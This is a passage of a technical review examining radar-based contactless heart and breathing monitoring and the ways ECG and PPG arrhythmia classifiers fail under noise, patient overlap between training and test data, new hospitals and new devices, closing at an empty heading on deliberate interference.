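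When two people are in the room, the radar has to separate their chest movements. If they sit at different distances, it can assign them to different range bins, as long as it uses a wide enough range of frequencies. Dobosz and colleagues could separate three people only when they used the system's full 1 GHz bandwidth. People at the same distance share a bin, so the radar has to separate them by direction, using several antennas.

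In *Robust multi-person vital-sign sensing in indoor environments using FMCW MIMO radar*, Lai, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured heart and breathing rates in up to three seated volunteers at a time. The average heart-rate error was 2.43 beats a minute, based on seven one-minute recordings of healthy people. The researchers told the software how many people were present, but on a ward, where visitors come and go, a monitor would have to detect the number of people itself. The average breathing error was 2.81 breaths a minute, and in one recording the radar gave 20 breaths a minute when the reference device, a finger clip, gave 12. Finger clips measure breathing only indirectly, so some of the error may come from the clip.

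The direction a person faces affects the reading because the chest moves mostly forwards and backwards. Dobosz and colleagues turned a volunteer in steps of 30 degrees, two metres from the antennas. At 60 degrees to one side, the radar gave a heart rate nine beats a minute too low, and at 60 degrees to the other side it gave no heart rate. With the volunteer's back to the antennas, it could measure only breathing. Accuracy also suffered with distance, and at four metres one reading was 20 breaths a minute instead of 14. A sweatshirt and a thick blanket made little difference. Most of these results are single readings, so they can't show how often each error occurs.

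*Preclinical evaluation of noncontact vital signs monitoring using real-time IR-UWB radar* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared radar with ECG in 50 cardiology outpatients, both lying down and sitting. The limits of agreement for heart rate were −11 to +14 beats a minute lying down and −15 to +16 sitting. The chest moves farther forward when a person sits, but the muscles that hold the body upright also cause small movements.

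### Fans, empty beds and stopped breathing

Radar software looks for regular movement, which many machines also produce. Sharma and colleagues name fans and ventilators (breathing machines) as possible causes of large errors, but none of the nine conditions in their laboratory tests included a fan. A fan that swings from side to side 12 times a minute could look like breathing. Measuring distance should help to separate the fan from the patient if the fan stands well behind the bed, but not if its draught moves the blanket.

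Radar may have trouble distinguishing a patient who has stopped breathing from an empty bed, because the only chest movement left is the heartbeat, the weakest part of the signal. A monitor that gives a reading only when it finds a clear rhythm may give none in either case, and it also gives none when the patient moves about. The radar that Park and colleagues used judged whether anyone was there by the amount of movement, which falls when breathing stops.

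The C300 reports presence and movement separately from the vital signs, which should help staff interpret a missing reading. Sharma and colleagues tested it on empty beds but not on people holding their breath, so their results don't show whether it can distinguish an absent patient from one who has stopped breathing.

Some pauses in breathing may not produce a blank reading. Szmola and colleagues set their software to accept breathing rates as low as six a minute. They warn that it might treat pauses as part of normal breathing, although a check on the regularity of breaths should prevent this. In obstructive sleep apnoea, the throat closes but the chest keeps moving, so a radar can register breathing when no air is flowing.

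### Separating the pulse from everything else

The software first subtracts the average signal, which removes most of the echoes from walls and furniture because they hardly change. A band-pass filter then keeps only the frequencies expected for a pulse. The filter that Park and colleagues used passed rates from about 50 to 130 beats a minute, so the device could not correctly report a heart rate of 140.

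Another method measures how fast the phase changes instead of the phase itself, which amplifies fast movements more than slow ones. A pulse of 75 a minute is five times as fast as a breathing rate of 15, so a breathing signal 25 times as large as the heartbeat signal becomes only five times as large. However, a breathing harmonic close to the pulse rate is amplified about as much as the pulse, so the method doesn't help separate the two.

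Marnach, Lücken and Diewald (2026) used this step with a 24 GHz radar in *Comprehensive signal processing approaches for non-contact heartbeat detection*. They subtracted a smoothed version of the signal to remove breathing, traced the outline of what remained and compared it with a bell-shaped template of a heartbeat. In a three-minute test, the average heart rate was 70.2 beats a minute, against 65.7 on the ECG. Rates calculated from single intervals between beats had a standard deviation of 19.2 beats a minute, against 2.3 on the ECG. Nearly all of the variation in the radar rates was error, and it would make a steady pulse look like AF.

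Marnach and colleagues keep only the middle half of the values in each 12-second window to steady the result. That makes sense for a heart-rate display, but in a patient with atrial fibrillation it would discard much of the irregularity that identifies the rhythm.

Lai and colleagues split the signal into nine components, each with a narrow range of frequencies, assigned those between 48 and 150 cycles a minute to the heart, and then filtered the result again to clean it up. A breathing harmonic at 60 cycles a minute falls within that range, so frequency alone can't distinguish it from a heartbeat. Dobosz and colleagues suggest using the first two or three breathing harmonics to distinguish the higher ones from the pulse. This could work well unless the pulse has the same frequency as a harmonic.

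Szmola and colleagues separated heartbeat from breathing by location. They mounted the radar at the foot of the bed, so that each range bin covered a different part of the body. The heartbeat appeared mostly in bins nearer the radar, towards the lower body, and breathing in bins farther up. Their stricter method accepted a bin only if its signal had the characteristic shape of a heartbeat. The more permissive method used the highest-ranked bin even when none was good, so it gave a heart rate about four times as often but with a much larger average error.

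A Kalman filter predicts the signal from its recent past and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The review *Non-Contact Measurement of Human Vital Signs in Dynamic Conditions Using Microwave Techniques* describes a system that combines a Kalman filter with other filters and keeps errors below 7% at various angles, distances and body positions. At a heart rate of 70 beats a minute, a 7% error is about five beats a minute. A Kalman filter can keep the estimate steady through a brief disturbance, but it may also respond late to a real jump in heart rate.

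### Learned models and small datasets

A neural network can learn to recover the pulse from examples instead of fixed rules. Training adjusts the network until its output from radar recordings matches a reference signal. The network could learn patterns that a simple filter would miss, such as how one person's breathing and heartbeat combine. It needs many varied examples, and radar researchers have few. Of the datasets in the survey by Shirazi and colleagues, 38% covered ten people or fewer, and 19% covered more than 25. The survey also describes a gap between performance in the laboratory and in real use.

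*Transformer-Based Heartbeat Monitoring with FMCW Radar Under Random Body Motion* (2026) used about 45 minutes of recordings, divided between sitting or lying still, deep breathing and random movement. A transformer is a neural network that can relate distant parts of a sequence to each other. The reference was a PPG signal, which movement also corrupts, so the network may have learned from incorrect reference data in the recordings with the most movement. An ECG would have been a safer reference.

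The most realistic dataset is also one of the smallest, with only three people. He, Xie and Ye (2025) recorded them with ultra-wideband radar for 58 hours of everyday life in cluttered rooms, for *How Much Can We Salvage in Disrupted RF Vital Signs Monitoring?* Many commercial radars give users only the calculated rates, so the researchers tried to correct those rates without the raw signal. A temporal convolutional network, which looks for patterns over time, doubled the share of heart-rate readings within five beats a minute of the reference. For breathing, a simple moving average increased the share within two breaths a minute by more than 20%.

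The repair doubled the share of heart-rate readings within five beats a minute of the true rate, so at least half of the unrepaired readings were off by more than that, a far worse result than in people told to lie still. A network given only a series of rates can learn to replace unusual values with typical ones, which lowers the average error in healthy people but could hide a real arrhythmia. The study had only three participants, so testing the network on a new person would leave at most two others to train it on.

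### Intensive care: 2.22 beats a minute, two-thirds of the time

For *Continuous Radar-based Heart Rate Monitoring using Autocorrelation-based Algorithm in Intensive Care Unit*, Seifizarei, Elnaggar and colleagues at the University of Turku placed a 140 GHz radar under the beds of 15 patients recovering from heart surgery in Maastricht. They recorded about 264 hours and used a portable ECG as the reference. Some of the researchers work for IMEC, the Belgian institute that developed the radar.

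The software first checks the breathing in each range bin. It accepts a bin only if the breathing is regular and between 10 and 20 breaths a minute, and it needs at least three such bins to calculate a heart rate. To find the rate, it compares the signal with delayed copies of itself. If the signal repeats every 0.8 seconds, the match is strongest at that delay, which gives 75 beats a minute. The software then discards any heart rate that differs by more than 16 beats a minute from the median of the surrounding minute.

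Selecting bins reduced the average error from 5.59 to 2.22 beats a minute, but it also reduced coverage from 98% to 66%. These averages give every patient equal weight, including one with only a 17-minute recording. Weighting patients by their amount of data gives an error of about 2.6 beats a minute and coverage of 62% with bin selection.

The researchers report that coverage exceeded 98% when patients were in normal rhythm, but their results for individual patients contradict this. Five of the 15 show the problem:

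| Patient | Time in normal rhythm | Coverage | Average error (beats a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98% | 84% | 1.65 |
| 9 | 91% | 48% | 3.11 |
| 1 | 61% | 50% | 5.35 |
| 8 | 38% | 74% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 4% | 39% | 4.93 |

Patient 9 was in normal rhythm 91% of the time but had a heart-rate reading only 48% of the time. Even if all those readings came during normal rhythm, they covered only 53% of it. The same calculation for all 15 patients gives an average of at most 82%. The 98% figure is also the coverage before bin selection, so the researchers may have mixed up the two. Arrhythmia probably explains some of the missing readings, but patient 9 must have lost many for other reasons, such as movement or position in bed.

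### Long-term care: ten minutes lying still

Sharma and colleagues tested the C300 on 45 patients, with a median age of 73, in American nursing and long-term care facilities. Each patient lay on their back for ten minutes, about a metre from the radar, and tried not to move or speak. The radar gave a breathing rate for 93.6% of the minutes and a heart rate for 89.6%. The heart rates were within five beats a minute of the ECG 95.1% of the time, and the limits of agreement were −2.9 to +2.5. The heart-rate comparison includes only 43 patients, so two had no usable pair of readings.

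These limits are much narrower than the roughly −13 to +15 that Park and colleagues found for another radar in 2021. Patients in both studies were asked to keep still, but the equipment and patients differed, so the comparison can't show how much the technology has improved.

A separate laboratory test of movement put 17 healthy people, all company employees or their friends and relatives, through nine conditions for two minutes each. Their median age was 34. The C300 gave no readings when they changed position, ate, stretched or sat up. It also gave none for an empty bed, even when someone moved around it as if changing the sheets. The researchers count these blanks as correct, which is reasonable because a blank is safer than a false pulse reading. But the test was short. With 17 people and one possible reading a minute, each condition gave 34 chances for a false reading, and none in 34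 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

When a volunteer lay still while a second person imitated bedside care, the radar produced a heart rate every minute, and 90.6% of these readings were within five beats per minute of the ECG. The uninterrupted readings are a good result, but they conflict with the researchers' own statement that the device gives no readings while a caretaker is at the bedside.

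### How a low error can hide the sickest patients

Suppose a patient's heart beats regularly for 90% of the day and irregularly for the other 10%. A radar's heart-rate readings are wrong by an average of one beat a minute during the regular periods and 20 during the irregular ones, so the average error over the whole day is 2.9 beats a minute. If the software withholds every reading during the irregular periods, the average error falls to 1.0 and coverage is still 90%, but the monitor gives no information when a doctor would most want it.

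If a patient develops pneumonia and starts to breathe 28 times a minute, the Turku software rejects the range bins and gives no heart rate. If a heart jumps from 80 to 150 beats a minute for 20 seconds, only about four of the 11 values in the surrounding minute are high, so the median stays at 80 and the software discards all four as errors. Seifizarei and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes arrhythmias, and they suggest looking for the patterns of particular arrhythmias instead. Park and colleagues avoided the problem by enrolling only patients in normal rhythm.

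Average coverage also hides large differences between patients. With the stricter method of Szmola and colleagues, heart-rate coverage differed by 39 percentage points between patients at the 10th and 90th percentiles. The permissive method gave more even coverage, but its accuracy still varied between patients. In the worst tenth of patients, changes in the radar's heart rate during the night were unrelated to changes in the true rate. A hospital would need to identify these patients before relying on the device.

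Missing readings also make work for nurses. In *Radar-Based Contactless Monitoring in Different Inpatient Nursing Care Settings*, Ritter-Herschbach, Hofstetter and colleagues (2026) describe a four-week trial of 16 radar units on a geriatric ward and a dialysis ward in Germany. Nurses took an average of 20 seconds to read a pulse and breathing rate from the radar, compared with 134 seconds to measure them by hand. But in five of the 31 timed measurements, the radar had no current value to read, and when it failed repeatedly, nurses had to go to the bedside to find the cause. Nurses on the dialysis ward could compare the radar with an ECG monitor, and they trusted it less when the two didn't match. The geriatric nurses, who otherwise measured by hand, were much keener to use it.

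### False alarms per patient-day

None of the studies cited here reports a rate of false alarms per patient-day. Most measure how far the readings are from a reference, which can't be converted into a number of alarms. An error of six beats a minute is harmless at a heart rate of 70 but can set off a false alarm in a patient just below the upper alarm limit.

Even very rare errors matter when a monitor takes readings all day. A monitor that gives one reading a minute with 90% coverage produces about 1,300 readings a day. If one in 1,000 wrongly crossed an alarm limit, a nursing home with 60 beds would have nearly 80 false alarms a day. The C300 study compared 403 heart-rate readings with the ECG, too few to tell whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or five in 1,000. The Turku recordings total 11 patient-days, so researchers could run an alarm rule over them to get a first rough estimate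 of the false-alarm rate.

The estimate would also depend on what the monitor does when it has no reading. The C300 had no heart rate for 10% of the minutes, even when patients were lying still. If it sounded an alarm for each of those minutes, there would be about 150 alarms a day per patient. Sounding an alarm only after five blank minutes in a row would probably prevent most of them, but that delay would be too long for a patient who has stopped breathing.

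## How classifiers fail when noise, patients or devices change

A disturbance that a person reading an ECG would ignore can change how software labels the recording. The way this happens depends on the kind of classifier. Three kinds are common, and each can work on the same ECG.

### How an artefact reaches the label

A support vector machine (SVM) works on a short list of numbers called features, such as the average heart rate and RMSSD, the measure of variation between successive intervals. During training it places a boundary between two classes of examples, leaving as wide a gap as it can on either side. For a new recording with features $\mathbf{x}$, it calculates

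$$f(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$. A positive result could mean AF and a negative one normal rhythm, and many programs use the result's distance from zero as a measure of confidence.

Suppose a heart beats steadily and the recording contains ten intervals of 0.8 seconds. RMSSD is 0. Then an electrode shifts and the software misses one beat in the middle, so it measures eight intervals of 0.8 seconds and one of 1.6. Two of the eight differences between neighbouring intervals are now 0.8 seconds, and the other six are still 0:

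$$\text{RMSSD}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2+0.8^2}{8}}=0.4\text{ s}=400\text{ ms}$$

The measured heart rate falls only from 75 to 67.5 beats a minute. But an SVM could use RMSSD alone, with a weight of 0.02 per millisecond and an offset of −2, which puts the boundary at 100 milliseconds. The missed beat would move its output from −2 to +6, so it would classify a perfectly regular rhythm as AF. The new output would be three times as far from the boundary, making the wrong classification look more certain than the correct one did.

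Many SVMs use a curved boundary, which they build by comparing the new recording with stored training examples $\mathbf{x}_i$:

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2}+b$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the example's class, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If a recording resembles none of the stored examples, every term in the sum is close to zero, so $b$ determines the label and the SVM gives all such recordings the same one.

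Movement can also flatten a real QRS complex, which makes the interval between beats appear too long, or produce a spike that resembles one, which makes an interval appear too short (Soumma, Arefeen and Ghasemzadeh, 2026). False beats caused errors in *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), a system in which a language model labels heartbeats with the help of a beat detector and other tools. When its developers inserted false beat markers into gaps between real beats, the system called 63.4% of these markers arrhythmic, mostly ventricular.

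A convolutional network can work without a beat detector. It slides short filters along the waveform, multiplying each filter's weights by the samples underneath and adding up the results. Training sets the weights, so one filter may come to respond to narrow spikes and another to broad waves, and later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes. A flattened QRS complex does less harm than in the SVM example, because no measured interval doubles. But electrode movement can produce an artefact shaped like a wide QRS complex, which can trigger the same response as a real ventricular beat. That one artefact can decide the label if the network keeps only the largest response in the recording. Averaging the responses reduces its influence, since half a second of artefact is only a twentieth of a ten-second recording.

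A recurrent network reads the signal one step at a time and carries a memory forward:

$$\mathbf{h}_t=\tanh(W\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+U\mathbf{x}_t+\mathbf{c})$$

Training sets the values of $W$, $U$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The new memory $\mathbf{h}_t$ depends on the current input $\mathbf{x}_t$ and the previous memory $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$, which helps the network follow a rhythm but also means an artefact can affect the labels of clean beats after it. If the memory keeps 90% of its content from one beat to the next, nearly half of a disturbance remains seven beats later.

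Soumma and colleagues met a similar problem in ARTA, a beat-finding program that stores recent intervals between beats but doesn't use a neural network. It collects possible beats from three detectors and chooses the sequence that makes the most plausible rhythm. On a set of difficult recordings, storing three intervals instead of five cut the average heart-rate error by 14.8%, because the program was less likely to carry a wrong rhythm forward.

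### Noise tests

To find out how much noise a classifier tolerates, researchers usually take a clean ECG and add noise in measured amounts. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the two in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_\text{signal}}{P_\text{noise}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the noise is a tenth as large as the ECG; at 10 it is about a third as large, at 6 half, and at 0 the two are equal. Much of the noise comes from the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database, which *DR-net-Mamba* (2026) describes as three half-hour recordings of slow baseline drift, muscle noise and electrode movement. The added noise is artificial in that it was never on that patient's trace, but measuring how well software recovers the true signal requires a clean copy, and naturally noisy recordings rarely have one, according to *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026).

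Soumma and colleagues added noise from electrode movement to ECGs from people on treadmills. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 decibels, ARTA's average heart-rate error was 0.52 beats a minute and a standard beat detector's was 0.50. At −2 decibels, where the noise is stronger than the ECG, ARTA's error rose to 3.9 and the standard detector's to 9.2. Accepting every beat that any of the three detectors proposed gave an average error of 63 beats a minute across all noise levels.

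Labelling beats is harder than counting them. Studies of this task often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, with 1 as perfect. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all types of beat, so rare types count as much as normal ones. *DeepArrhythmia* gives results for two kinds of noise:

| SNR | Correct beats, random noise | Macro-F1, random noise | Correct beats, baseline drift | Macro-F1, baseline drift |
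|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 84.8% | 0.561 | 84.8% | 0.561 |
| 12 decibels | 84.1% | 0.541 | 84.4% | 0.548 |
| 6 decibels | 82.0% | 0.487 | 84.3% | 0.541 |

The share of beats classified correctly hardly changes, but macro-F1 drops by 0.074 under random noise because the errors fall mostly on abnormal beats. The test was also easier than real use, because the developers gave the system the true beat positions at every noise level to isolate the effect of noise on the waveform. In a real recording, noise would disrupt beat detection as well. In the developers' separate test with false beat markers, F1 for early beats from the upper chambers fell by 0.30.

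*TRACE* (2026) reports much more trouble with baseline drift. On two of its three ECG collections, the models its developers trained in the same way had macro-F1 scores between 0.23 and 0.50 under drift. The two results are compatible because *DeepArrhythmia* removes slow drift before it labels the beats, while the *TRACE* test added drift after that stage of processing. The same disturbance can be harmless or serious depending on whether a filter removes it before classification, so an SNR figure means little without a description of the whole processing chain.

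The noise level in everyday recordings is also uncertain. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) takes 10 decibels as a realistic level for portable ECGs, based on earlier measurements of muscle noise, and finds only a marginal loss in AF detection at that level. It had no comparable measurements for drift or mains interference and used 10 decibels for those as well.

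### When the same patient is in training and test data

A fair test of a classifier uses recordings from patients who were not in the training data. If researchers pool all the heartbeats and split them at random, beats from the same person end up in both the training and test sets. Each person's beats have a characteristic shape, and a network can memorise that shape together with its label. According to *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025), scores from tests with random splits often approach 100%.

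*DeepArrhythmia* measured the effect by testing one convolutional network on the same database with two ways of splitting the data. The network recognised 9.7% of early beats from the upper chambers when no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, and 90.0% when the data were split at random. For fusion beats, which blend a normal beat with a ventricular one, the figure rose from 0.5% to 87.5%. The network's design was the same in both tests, so nearly all of its apparent accuracy on these beats came from training on the same patients it was tested on.

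Some popular test sets can't test classifiers fairly. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines the UCR Archive, a standard collection for comparing time-series classifiers. All 200 beats in one of its ECG datasets come from a single recording of one patient, so a program with a perfect score on that dataset may be unable to classify anyone else's heartbeat.

In other collections the overlap is hard to check. A large Chinese release of ECGs, from Chapman University, Shaoxing and Ningbo, has no patient identifiers. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) treats each of its recordings as a separate patient. The researchers checked for and ruled out near-identical recordings among people with the disorder, but this check could miss two ECGs from the same person taken years apart, because they can look quite different.

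Pretraining can also cause leakage. A pretrained model first learns general patterns from a large archive, usually without the diagnosis it will later predict, and researchers then train it for a specific task. *PACE-ECG* (2026) reports that every patient in its internal test set was also in its pretraining archive, though not necessarily with the diagnosis. The paper also reports tests on separate groups from Boston and Atlanta, which give a better idea of how the model would perform elsewhere.

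### Another hospital's patients

Keeping patients separate doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work on data from a new source. In *DeepArrhythmia*, the developers trained three classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others without any adjustment. Two of the datasets in the table come from the MIT-BIH family of portable recordings, and VitalDB comes from patients having surgery. The figures are the share of beats that each classifier labelled correctly:

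| Training data | Test data | SVM | Convolutional network | *DeepArrhythmia* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH Supraventricular | Same dataset, new patients | 93.7% | 81.4% | 95.3% |
| MIT-BIH Supraventricular | MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 88.3% | 7.4% | 93.5% |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | Same dataset, new patients | 93.7% | 76.0% | 95.2% |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | VitalDB | 67.4% | 67.1% | 55.1% |
| VitalDB | Same dataset, new patients | 75.0% | 78.6% | 90.2% |
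| VitalDB | MIT-BIH Supraventricular | 45.1% | 7.6% | 9.4% |

The convolutional network's accuracy fell to only 7.4%. About 88% of the beats in that test set are normal, so at least four in every five beats must have been normal ones that the network called abnormal. A monitor using that classifier would sound its alarm almost continuously.

The SVM seems to hold up better, but much of its score doesn't reflect an ability to detect abnormal beats. It scored exactly 67.35% on VitalDB whichever of the other datasets it had trained on, because it called nearly every beat normal. An SVM with a curved boundary can do this when nothing resembles its stored examples. A monitor that did this would be quiet but useless. *TransECG-SSL* (2026) reports that a program which always answers "normal" would be right 85% to 89% of the time on three common datasets. The program's balanced accuracy, the average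 of its sensitivity for each type of beat, would be no better than chance.

The datasets' different mixes of beats explain some of these failures. Abnormal beats that start in the heart's upper chambers make up 29% of beats in VitalDB, compared with 7% in the MIT-BIH Supraventricular data. After training on VitalDB, *DeepArrhythmia* overestimated the frequency of abnormal beats and reported one abnormal type far too often. Differences in sampling rate, leads and equipment probably contributed too, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these factors.

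Programs that aren't trained on data can also fail on new patients. ARTA's average error rose from 1.8 beats a minute on the treadmill recordings to 10.1 on long clinical recordings from people with heart disease, with the same kind and amount of added noise. Soumma and colleagues attribute this to unusual beat shapes, irregular rhythms, different leads and existing noise in the recordings. ARTA rejects beats that don't fit the rhythm, which helps remove artefacts but can also remove real beats when the patient has an arrhythmia.

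### Another device

Sampling rate is the simplest difference between devices. *FOUND-AF* (Taleshinosrati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four AF datasets with rates from 128 to 300 samples a second. If a network trained on ECGs at 128 samples a second were given one at 250 without conversion, a heart rate of 75 beats a minute would look like 38, and a normal QRS complex lasting 100 milliseconds would seem to last 195, wide enough to suggest a ventricular beat. Software can prevent this by resampling the signal, as *FOUND-AF* did, but it needs the original rate to do so.

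Filters are harder to correct for, because resampling can't restore the detail they remove. Taleshinosrati and colleagues kept frequencies from 0.5 to 30 cycles a second, while other researchers keep everything up to 150. The narrower filter rounds off the QRS complex and makes it a little lower and wider, so a network trained only on sharp complexes could misread it.

A firmware update can change a watch's filter, beat detector or decision rule without changing its appearance. At 130 beats a minute, for example, Apple's first ECG algorithm would have given no result, while the one tested in Bordeaux might have given a diagnosis. Published accuracy figures therefore apply to a specific software version as well as a specific device. None of the experiments described here compares the same device before and after an update.

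Electrode position changes the shape of every ECG wave. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) took seven published pretrained models, trained each one further on 12-lead hospital ECGs, and tested them without adjustment on real recordings from a handheld device and a chest patch. On hospital ECGs, the models had average AUCs between 0.86 and 0.90. Their AUCs were between 0.41 and 0.81 on the handheld recordings and between 0.48 and 0.70 on the patch recordings, so some did no better than guessing.

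Six of the seven models require 12 leads, so the researchers put the single lead in one slot and filled the rest with zeros. A detached electrode also produces a flat line, so the model cannot distinguish a lead that was never recorded from one that has failed. The patch's position on the chest matches no standard lead, and the choice of slot greatly affected performance. One model, ST-MEM, had an AUC of 0.82 with the patch signal in the V4 slot and 0.50 with the same signal in the lead III slot.

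The alarm thresholds failed even worse than the ranking. The researchers set each model's AF threshold to give 90% specificity on hospital ECGs, then applied it to the handheld recordings. Four models flagged almost every recording as AF, with a specificity of at most 6.2%. The other three detected at most 11% of the AF recordings. A hospital could not have predicted either failure from the original 90% specificity.

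Much of this loss is avoidable. When Coppola and colleagues chose the threshold using only lead I of the hospital ECGs, without any data from the handheld device, the balanced accuracy of one model, ECG-JEPA, rose from about 50% to 79.9% on the handheld recordings. Developers can also train models to work with fewer leads if they know in advance which leads will be available. In a 2021 international competition, scores differed by less than 2% between 12 leads and two, although the two leads came from hospital machines. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) warns that hospital recordings of lead I are only a stand-in for wearable recordings because they lack the wearer's movement.

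### Confident errors

A classifier's errors would be less serious if they came with low confidence. But neural networks typically turn their internal scores into probabilities that add up to 100% over the labels they were trained on. A network trained only on "AF" and "normal" has to divide the whole 100% between them, even when the input is noise from a loose strap. Large inputs can make this worse. If the scores for the two labels are 2 and 0, the standard formula gives the first a probability of 88%. If a violent artefact doubles the scores to 4 and 0, the probability rises to 98%, although the recording contains no more information about the heart.

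Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, compared two detectors that use pulse signals from the wrist (PPG). One was a convolutional network that read the PPG waveform, and the other used features of rhythm irregularity and a measure of signal quality. They trained both on data from 34 patients in cardiac rehabilitation and tested them on 260,000 simulated 25-second signals, most of which contained 4 to 12 seconds of artefact.

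With 12 seconds of artefact from a sensor shifting on the skin, the network's sensitivity fell from 92% to 40%, and the feature-based detector's fell from 94% to 63%. Conformal prediction, a standard check, marked only 6% of the network's answers as uncertain, compared with 34% of the feature-based detector's. Discarding uncertain answers removed 6% to 12% of the network's false positives and 36% to 64% of the feature-based detector's.

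Conformal prediction uses a separate set of examples to decide how strong a score must be before the software can rule out a label. If the software rules out both labels or neither, the result is uncertain. The method can guarantee that the true label is kept in, for example, 90% of cases, but only when new signals resemble those examples, which they no longer do once the sensor shifts.

The results also make it harder to say whether hand-made features or networks work better. Sološenko and colleagues found the feature-based detector better on clean signals and with short artefacts, but Zhao and colleagues found that movement affected a network much less than RMSSD alone. Unlike RMSSD alone, the feature-based detector had the advantage of an input that measured signal quality. A network could receive the same input in one of its later layers.

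*DeepArrhythmia* is well calibrated on new patients from a dataset it was trained on, where its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points. Its developers note that this calibration may not carry over to other datasets, so they choose a new confidence threshold for each one. That requires labelled recordings from the new source, which a hospital or watch maker may not have.

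### Signal-quality gates

A signal-quality check, or gate, is well justified because accuracy falls with signal quality. *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports this even for the fairly easy task of telling AF from normal rhythm. ARTA can rank recordings by reliability without knowing the true heart rate, using signs such as whether its three detectors agree. On the clinical recordings, keeping the 80% ranked most reliable cut the average error from 10.1 to 8.9 beats a minute. Keeping only the top half cut it to 7.4, a modest gain for losing half the data.

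A signal-quality gate can also reject abnormal heartbeats as noise. The gate in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) accepted 98.2% of the signal from people in normal rhythm and 2.2% of pure noise, but only 76.9% of the signal in a standard arrhythmia database. Some of the rejected signal may have been noisy, but the researchers found that the gate tended to fail on unusual waveforms, such as paced beats mixed with extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart.

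If a classifier detects 95% of the arrhythmias it receives and the signal-quality gate passes 76.9% of them, the device as a whole detects 73%. Testing only the recordings that the gate accepts would still give 95%. Developers can check for these missed arrhythmias by reporting how much signal the gate rejects for each rhythm, and by testing the gate on clean recordings of abnormal hearts.

### Training with noise

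Another approach is to train the classifier on noisy signals. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, using ECGs from 2,678 people who had AF, a lowered ST segment or a normal ECG. They converted the signals into two kinds of image and added noise at 5 to 10 decibels.

A network trained on clean ECGs scored a macro-F1 of 0.70 or 0.79 on other clean ECGs, depending on the kind of image. On noisy ECGs, its score fell by up to 0.18. When trained and tested on ECGs with all three types of noise, the network scored 0.65 or 0.77. Its score fell by less than 0.05 on clean ECGs, so training on noisy ECGs did little harm.

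The benefit may be smaller with new kinds of noise. Venton and colleagues drew the noise for training and testing from the same 30 minutes of recordings. Even with different patients in each set, the network could have learned the peculiarities of that noise, which is also a form of leakage. *DR-net-Mamba* avoided this overlap by using the first 15 minutes of each noise recording for training and the rest for validation and testing. That is better, but both parts still came from the same electrodes on the same day.

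### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on millions of recordings should help with unfamiliar patients and devices because it exposes the model to more variety. *Sensing Cardiac Health Across Scenarios and Devices* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) describes the broadest example, the cardiac sensing foundation model (CSFM). The model was pretrained on ECGs, PPG signals and written reports from about 1.7 million people. It learned to fill in hidden parts of each signal, including whole channels, so it can accept different combinations of leads and sensors.

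CSFM's gains vary by task. In predicting death within a year from a 12-lead ECG, it had an AUC of 0.844, compared with 0.816 for the best network trained from scratch. For this comparison, the researchers kept the test patients out of the pretraining data. Models moved from 12 leads to one did poorly across 44 diagnoses, though CSFM's macro-F1 of 0.226 was higher than the best conventional network's 0.202. With only a tenth of the training data, CSFM scored 0.182 and the best conventional network scored 0.147.

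The largest improvement was in estimating blood pressure. The largest version of CSFM, using ECG and PPG together, had an average error of 4.4 mmHg for the upper (systolic) reading, compared with 8.1 for the best conventional network. CSFM's error rose to 9.1 with PPG alone. The test allowed calibration to individual patients, so errors would probably be larger in people new to the system. Coping with an absent PPG signal is also a different problem from coping with a corrupted one, and the difference matters for software that checks VT alarms.

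Coppola and colleagues built a smaller model, RELAY, to handle missing leads. They trained it on 9.2 million ECGs, using a random selection of leads each time, and it leaves out any lead that is absent. Its AUC was 0.88 on the handheld recordings and 0.82 on the patch recordings, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 for the best of the seven other models. In a controlled comparison, filling the absent leads with zeros instead of leaving them out lowered AUC by about 0.06.

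RELAY would still be unusable as an AF alarm without recalibration. With its hospital threshold, it detected 98.7% of the AF in the handheld recordings, but its specificity was 41.4%. If one recording in ten showed AF, about 16% of its AF findings would be correct. RELAY and all the other models also did little better than chance at recognising extra beats from the upper chambers. Software that relies on timing can mistake these beats for AF.

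A model pretrained on a very large set of ECGs can rank first in one comparison and trail another model in a different one. Taleshinosrati and colleagues compared nine pretrained models on four AF datasets and ranked ECGFounder, which learned from over ten million ECGs, first overall. On the handheld recordings in the study by Coppola and colleagues, ECGFounder had an AUC of 0.78 for AF, compared with 0.88 for ECG-JEPA. The results probably differ because Taleshinosrati and colleagues trained a new final classifier on each dataset, while Coppola and colleagues allowed no training on the device's recordings. The first comparison is more relevant to a hospital that has labelled recordings from its own monitors, and the second to a maker launching a new device without such recordings.

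### Deliberate interference

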